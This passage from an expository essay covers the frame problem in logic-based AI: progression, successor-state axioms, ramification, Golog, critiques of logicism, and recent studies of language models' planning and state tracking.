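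Deciding what to forget is the difficult part. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of the vase and the cup is broken, and exactly one of the vase and the plate. It then repairs the vase. If it deletes both sentences because they mention the vase's old condition, it loses their implication that the cup and the plate are either both broken or both intact. To keep this, the robot must work out what follows if the vase was broken and what follows if it was not, and join the two results with "or". Each additional fact that an action can affect doubles the number of cases. Some actions affect an unlimited number of objects, and Fangzhen Lin and Reiter proved in 1997 that progression in general requires second-order logic.

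Claßen and Liu studied three classes of action for which first-order logic is enough, and proved how large the new description can become:

| Class | What an action may change | Growth in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | Only the objects it names, as when the robot drops a vase | Linear |
| Normal | Other objects too, as when a bomb explodes, under conditions that involve only local-effect fluents | Quadratic |
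| Acyclic | Other objects too, under conditions that may involve one another but not in a circle | Linear |

The normal and acyclic classes also restrict the form of the initial description. For local-effect actions the exact bound is O(2^c(n + m)), where n is the size of the initial description, m the size of the successor-state axioms and c the number of facts the action can affect. The growth is linear because a fixed vocabulary puts a constant limit on c.

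They also proved that some decidable descriptions stay decidable when progressed. For instance, if the description and the axioms for the action use at most two variables, so does the progressed description, and a program can always determine whether it implies an answer. This could still take exponential time or worse. The size bounds apply only to a single action, so a description could still double in size at every step of a long plan. Claßen and Liu add that the full formalism still lacks implementations and benchmarks.

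### Why the solution works only "sometimes"

In his paper's subtitle, Reiter calls the solution "simple" but adds "(sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that it covers actions that happen one at a time, have definite results and take no time, provided the effect axioms include all indirect effects. It does not cover flipping a coin, because "heads or tails" is not a condition that makes one particular fluent true. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add that the formalism has no hidden actions by others and no continuous actions, such as pushing an object from one place to another.

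Hidden actions undermine the assumption that the lists are complete. De Giacomo and Levesque describe a robot that closes a door in a building with other occupants. Its axiom implies that the door stays closed, but somebody may open it. They therefore let an axiom apply only under a condition, which they call a guard:

alone(s) → (doorOpen(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = open(x) ∨ (doorOpen(x, s) ∧ a ≠ close(x)))

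When the robot is in front of the door, another guarded axiom lets it rely on its sensor. If a security robot closes a door and later finds it open, it can infer that it is not alone. But some questions no longer have an answer, because the robot may have neither a sensor reading nor a guard it can prove.

Indirect effects cause a different failure. Suppose the axiom for an object's location lists only the action of moving that object. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, the theory implies that the spoon in the cup stays behind. Adding a constraint that a cup's contents are always where the cup is makes the theory contradictory, because a successor-state axiom, unlike a frame default, allows no exceptions. Whoever writes the axiom has to add moving the container to the list of actions that change the spoon's location.

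McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, automates this for some constraints. In her example, a power plant's pump feeds water to a boiler. If the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a pipe called the header. When somebody turns on the pump, a method that only minimises change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. Each involves one further change, much like the two models of the shooting problem.

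McIlraith solves this by reading the constraint in one direction, as a statement of what makes water enter the header and not of what makes pumps fail. Her procedure then adds the constraint to the list of causes for the water. Whether water enters after an action now depends on whether the pump is on after that action, and the pump's own axiom expresses this condition in terms of the action and the situation before it. The procedure requires the constraints to form layers, with no circular dependencies. It therefore can't handle two coupled railway wagons, since moving either one moves the other.

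She also proved that a form of circumscription with priorities gives the same successor-state axioms, and that it gives Reiter's axioms when actions have no indirect effects. For these theories, minimising change in the right order is equivalent to listing causes completely, but the list is much easier to compute with.

### Golog

Reiter, Hector Levesque and three colleagues built a programming language on basic action theories, which they presented in *Golog* (1997). The programmer supplies axioms about the preconditions and effects of actions and about the initial situation, and the interpreter uses them to keep track of the world. The primitive steps of a program are actions from the theory. Besides the usual tests and loops, a program can leave choices open:

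- While some object is broken, choose a broken object x.
- Do pickup(x), then repair(x).

The interpreter looks for choices that make every action possible and allow the program to finish. If one of the broken objects is too heavy to lift, the interpreter finds no such choices, and the robot does not start. A program with no open choices runs much like an ordinary one, while a program made up almost entirely of open choices is a planning problem, so the programmer decides how much the interpreter has to search.

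In 1997 the robot RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. It used Golog to turn a request for a tour into a sequence of movements and explanations. Other software translated these into motor commands and steered the robot around the visitors. The original Golog could not describe continuous movement or uncertain results, so it determined which exhibit came next but not how to get there through a crowd. Later versions, such as ConGolog and IndiGolog, added concurrent actions and sensor readings during execution.

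### Action theories in 2026

One current use is to identify which action in a history caused an outcome. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, build on an earlier definition by Khan and Yves Lespérance, under which the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true for the last time. Suppose the cooling system of a nuclear plant fails, an engineer fixes it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being out of order at the end. The repair counts as an indirect cause, which is a little odd if the question is who to blame, but failing has the precondition that the system is working, so the second failure could not have happened without the repair.

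The 2026 paper extends the definition to quantities that change between actions. In its example, the reactor core heats up by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling has failed and 100 if both have happened. Ordinary successor-state axioms describe the pipe and the cooling system, and a further axiom defines the temperature in terms of their states. Khan and colleagues give two definitions of a primary cause for such effects and prove that the two agree. One of them supports a test of whether the effect would have happened without the action.

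Another use concerns agent harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools, checks its requests and carries them out. A harness can add or remove tools while it is running, whereas a basic action theory has a fixed set of actions. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) lets actions change the theory itself. It uses causal laws from the action language C+ rather than successor-state axioms, with a built-in assumption of inertia.

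In Ji's example, an agent has to compute 23 × 17 but has no calculator. The action load(cal) adds a calculator module with new fluents, new actions such as multiply(23, 17), and the laws that govern them. The laws in force before loading determine whether the harness may load the module, and the module's constraints on states apply as soon as it is loaded. Unloading removes the calculator's actions and its stored answer, 391. If the harness reloads the calculator, it starts without an answer, so unloading and reloading a tool need not restore the earlier state.

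A designer can use such a model to check whether adding a tool alters what existing actions do, or whether a goal is still reachable after a change. Ji gives conditions under which a new module leaves existing behaviour intact, and compares finite models with recorded runs of three harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands). Checking one proposed step takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a goal is reachable is PSPACE-complete, as hard in the worst case as ordinary planning with a fixed set of actions.

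## Why logic-based AI stalled

Logicism is the programme of writing down in formal logic what an intelligent agent knows and having the agent reason largely by deduction. Reichgelt (1987) listed McCarthy, Hayes, Bob Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and McDermott among those who had adopted it. By then McDermott had given it up. His paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" appeared in 1987 with replies from other researchers.

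The frame problem was probably not the main reason logic-based AI stalled. The Yale shooting problem damaged confidence in nonmonotonic logic in 1986, and McDermott, who had helped to find it, recanted the same year. But Reiter published his successor-state axioms in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 1997 book, describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". If the frame problem had been the main obstacle, solving it should have helped more, but logicism did not regain its former place in AI.

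### How much of thinking is deduction

McDermott's argument starts with Hayes's proposal, in the late 1970s, to formalise everyday knowledge of the physical world, such as how liquids spread, before anyone wrote a program to use it. Progress was slow, which McDermott attributed to the plan's assumption that a good part of thinking is deduction. The plan needed this assumption so that researchers could test axioms without a program, by checking whether the right conclusions followed. McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In one of his examples, a person sees an empty soda cup and infers that somebody probably drank the soda. This does not follow deductively, since the soda may have spilled.

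*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note from McCarthy's files, contains a reply to that sentence. It argues that the important question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. For example, recognising that an ALGOL program tests for prime numbers became a deduction only when somebody gave ALGOL a formal semantics. The note adds that every such advance took years of painfully slow work, and that everyday physics would too.

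McCarthy granted part of the objection in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He wrote that inferring the cause of the empty cup takes something besides deduction, though deduction is essential too. In his view, planners do something very like proving that a plan works, but within a simplified model of the situation, and they need other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits. He also thought Hayes was on the wrong track in describing everything as pieces of space and time, because everyday reasoners have no exact theory, few measurements and no clear boundary between what they are watching and the rest of the world. McCarthy expected an adequate formalism to take years and probably "a touch of genius", which comes close to conceding McDermott's complaint about progress.

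Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the critique but thought McDermott had given up too much. He argued that most conclusions that follow from an agent's beliefs aren't worth drawing, and that which ones are depends on what the agent wants. Of two agents with the same beliefs, one could therefore be intelligent and the other stupid. So Doyle wanted researchers to specify preferences and plans as well as facts, but still before programming. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, was more critical. He credited logicists with stressing what an agent needs to know, but argued that their hope of describing knowledge independently of its use had led them into purely formal questions.

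McDermott's objection is stronger against logicism as a theory of thinking than against deduction as a tool. Golog, for example, gets useful answers by deduction once someone supplies a model of the robot's world. It is much less clear how a program could deduce such a model.

In *Logic in AI* (1986), McCarthy put his hopes in nonmonotonic reasoning. He admitted that he would keep using logic even if the outlook were as gloomy as McDermott believed, largely because that was what he knew how to do. McDermott had not specified an alternative. McCarthy wrote in his notes on the critique that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find something a lot better that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a new formalism for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

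### What an expressive language costs

In papers from the mid-1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed that a small increase in what a language can express can make reasoning in it require far more computation. They compared two languages for describing classes of things. Both can express "a person whose children are all doctors", but only the larger one can restrict the relation, as in "a person whose male children are all doctors". They studied how hard it is to determine whether one description covers everything that another does. In the smaller language, the time needed grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length. In the larger one, the problem is co-NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no procedure can answer every such question in polynomial time. The situation calculus uses full first-order logic, and sometimes a more expressive logic, so a search for a proof may never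 end.

One response is to use a weaker language, as STRIPS did. Its descendants became very good at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that the best classical planner tested solved 234 of 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. The trade-off helps explain why logic survived in specialised tools but did not produce a general reasoner.

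Computational hardness is less convincing as an explanation of the whole decline. Hardness in the worst case does not make typical questions hard, and the same limits apply to every other kind of program. A system can avoid some of the computation by accepting answers that are occasionally wrong, as people do. Logicists could have accepted such errors too, but they would still have needed the axioms.

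### Writing common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which began in 1984 with a ten-year plan, was the largest attempt to encode common sense in a logical language. Lenat hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to acquire the rest by reading. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over the following decades, but reading never replaced most of their work. Cyc's designers also found that general deduction took a lot of computation. They kept an "epistemological level" for stating knowledge and a "heuristic level" with many special-purpose reasoning methods, a division similar to the one in the 1969 paper.

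Contradictions were another difficulty, besides size. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that any large body of knowledge contains them because it comes from many people at different times. In his example, reasonable theories lead to opposite conclusions about whether the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a particular day, and deduction cannot settle which to believe. In classical logic, a single contradiction also implies every other sentence. Hewitt proposed keeping deduction inside small, consistent "microtheories" and using debate and negotiation between them. Cyc's designers also divided its contents into microtheories that may contradict one another.

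Cyc is imperfect evidence because it was one project with one design, and outsiders had few published results to compare with those of other systems. A defender could reasonably say that it needed more money or better tools. But language models later acquired broad, if unreliable, everyday knowledge from text written for other purposes, without anyone stating it as axioms. This makes the effort of writing knowledge by hand the most persuasive of the explanations discussed so far.

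### Knowing what is relevant

When knowledge is divided into microtheories, someone still has to determine which of them is relevant to a given problem. Philosophers drew a general version of this difficulty, called the epistemological frame problem, from the original frame problem. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine.

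Dennett later illustrated the problem with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too and explodes. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. The designers then add a procedure for setting irrelevant conclusions aside, and the new robot is still outside the room setting aside thousands of them when the bomb explodes. A successor-state axiom would not help, because it specifies exactly what an action changes without identifying which changes the robot should consider.

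Relevance also depends on the task. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a tea-making robot needs to infer that it can now fill the cup, while a cleaning robot needs to infer that the shelf is now clear. Hubert Dreyfus argued that writing rules for each context leads to a regress, because a program can recognise a context only by its relevant features and needs a broader context to determine which features are relevant.

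McDermott answered that people miss consequences too, as any novice chess player does. A reasoner with limited time has to stop somewhere, so a robot that overlooks the spoon in the cup is no more irrational than a person. Fodor replied that this does not explain where to stop. McDermott's point is a good answer to anyone who demands that a robot revise all its beliefs correctly, but Fodor is right that it does not help an engineer write the stopping rule.

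Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can represent this change concisely, so the example does not revive the technical problem. But it shows that the law of inertia works only with a sensible choice of properties, and in a logicist program a person makes that choice.

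Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether 13 models could judge relevance. She gave them ten facts about a city, such as a broken-down car and mimosa in bloom, and asked which affected the route to a library. She then changed the scenario by closing a path and adding a trip to a museum. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five trials each. But Fodor worried that anything a reasoner knows might turn out to matter, and a prompt that lists only ten candidate facts removes most of that difficulty.

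Everyday use of language models is better evidence. They answer questions on almost any subject, which requires them to pick out relevant information much of the time. Fodor thought the problem was a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation. As a prediction about what computers could do, that now looks wrong. Dreyfus's regress is still an argument against programs that rely on handwritten rules of relevance, because someone has to write the rules. Cyc had the same difficulty.

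### The approach that the 1969 paper rejected

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text. McCarthy and Hayes had considered the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence continues, and called it "metaphysically adequate but epistemologically inadequate". Describing a person's experience as a sequence of events contradicts no facts, but such a description cannot in practice express what the person knows.

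McCarthy and Hayes saw two problems with treating intelligence as the ability to predict sequences. Our knowledge covers many separate aspects of the world, so a machine that received experience as one undifferentiated sequence would first have to decode it, a harder task than any the sequence predictors were attempting. Our knowledge also doesn't let us predict exact sequences. Someone watching a football game may correctly expect a tired team to start fumbling, but doesn't predict every movement of the players or flicker of light.

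Language models avoid the first objection because they learn from text, which people have already divided into words for things, properties and events. McCarthy and Hayes themselves cited ordinary language as obviously adequate for the facts people tell one another. Models avoid the second objection because they assign probabilities to possible next words and don't have to predict the exact one. If a match report mentions that a team is tired, the next sentence is more likely to mention a fumble, so the sort of knowledge the football fan has helps a model predict the text.

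Their verdict was therefore wrong about what sequence prediction could achieve. Their related criticism of an attempt to evolve programs by random mutation has held up better. They wrote that learning a new fact does not correspond to a small change in the program's code. Similarly, nobody can insert a sentence among a language model's billions of numerical weights. But a user can put the sentence in the prompt, and the model often acts on it, which is much what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker.

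In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes also mentioned that artificial intelligence might be achieved without understanding it, by simulating natural selection among computer programs. They thought this might work but would be dangerous, because the designer would not know how the resulting program thought, and it "might get out of control". They expected their own approach, which relied on understanding intelligence, to succeed sooner. Training a language model shares the feature that worried them, although it is not simulated evolution. The designers do not write the resulting mechanisms, and other researchers have to discover them by experiment.

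Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how language models keep track of objects as they are placed, moved or removed. They found no description of the world that the models update after each action. Instead, the models gather the relevant information all at once, when the question becomes clear. The models handle removal with a fragile "suppression tag" that applies globally. From this, the researchers predicted several kinds of mistake, which the models did make.

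### Testing language models on actions

In 1998, McCarthy proposed testing how easily a system can take in a new circumstance by giving it variations of a well-known puzzle. In the original puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. In one of McCarthy's variations, only one missionary and one cannibal can row.

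In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) tried 17 versions. In their system, a language model translates the English description into rules in BC+, an action language related to C+. A solver then searches for a plan, and the model revises the rules based on the solver's output. In experiments from 2024, GPT-4 solved three versions on its own, o1-preview solved seven, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none. LLM+AL, which used o1-preview to write the rules, also solved seven without help.

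The advantage of the rules was that a person could repair them. An average of 3.1 corrections per puzzle was enough to solve the other ten puzzles, whereas 50 rounds of pointing out GPT-4's mistakes did not help it. Across these and 13 other puzzles, the final programs had 25 faulty or missing rules, 12 of which the model had left out. The model did much of the work of writing axioms, but producing a complete set remained difficult.

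Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, used progression without a solver. A language model extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from a description. It then takes one action at a time, checks the preconditions and writes out the state of every object afterwards. Finally it answers the question from the last state. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, some of the scores were:

| Task | Asked directly | With ProRAC |
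|---|---|---|
| Blocks: does the plan reach the goal? | 88.7% | 100% |
| Satellites: what are the effects? | 79.1% | 100% |
| Crates and trucks: what is the state? | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| Visiting places on a grid: what is the state? | 80.0% | 53.3% |

The method often made the smaller GPT-4o-mini perform worse. Wu and Liu found wrong answers in one of their three benchmarks and corrected those they noticed, so small differences in the last three rows deserve little weight. They suggest that results on the grid task were poor because its description lists every connection between places. ProRAC makes the model write out what has not changed after every action, a step that STRIPS avoided in 1971.

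They link the models' mistakes to three classic problems. Sometimes an object unrelated to an action changed anyway (the frame problem). Sometimes the model moved a block but did not notice that the block underneath was now clear (ramification). It also invented preconditions or failed to see that an action's preconditions were met (qualification). The comparison fits ramification better than the other two. The frame problem is about how to state what stays the same, and these models did not have to write axioms. The qualification problem is that an action's preconditions can never be fully listed, but the prompt listed them, so ignoring them is a failure to follow instructions.

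Newer language models do much better at planning. Corrêa reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the planners, and GPT-3.5 had solved none. Scores fell when the descriptions used meaningless names, but Gemini was still competitive with the best planners.

Keeping track of a long series of changes remains difficult. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents a test with four levels. Variables keep their first value at the lowest level, and can receive new values at the next. At the third, a new value can depend on the old one, as when someone flips a switch. The fourth covers every kind of change that a system with finitely many states can undergo. No pretrained model in the test, including closed frontier models, reliably solved even the third level. A successor-state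 axiom for the switch is short:

on(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = flip ∧ ¬on(s)) ∨ (on(s) ∧ a ≠ flip)

An ordinary program can apply it a million times without a mistake.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied two small Qwen models that had to obey a lock whose state could change. The models broke the rule less often mainly when they wrote out their reasoning just before each action. When they had only their earlier notes, they responded little to later events that made a note wrong. An accurate table of the current state did not have the same benefit as fresh reasoning.

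Another remedy is to have a conventional program do the work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but fails to follow it, and recommends running the algorithm in an external interpreter. Models can also supply the input for a planner. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate video-game testers' informal goals into PDDL, a standard planning language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

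McCarthy would have recognised these combinations as a return of logic, but only part of his bet has come true, because the language model supplies the common sense and people add formal methods where they need exact bookkeeping or a result they can check. Sometimes a separate plan is unnecessary. *Embo-Harness* (2026), which ran robot experiments with models from the GPT-6 family, found that an extra model call to divide the task into steps before the robot moved made the robot slower and no more successful.
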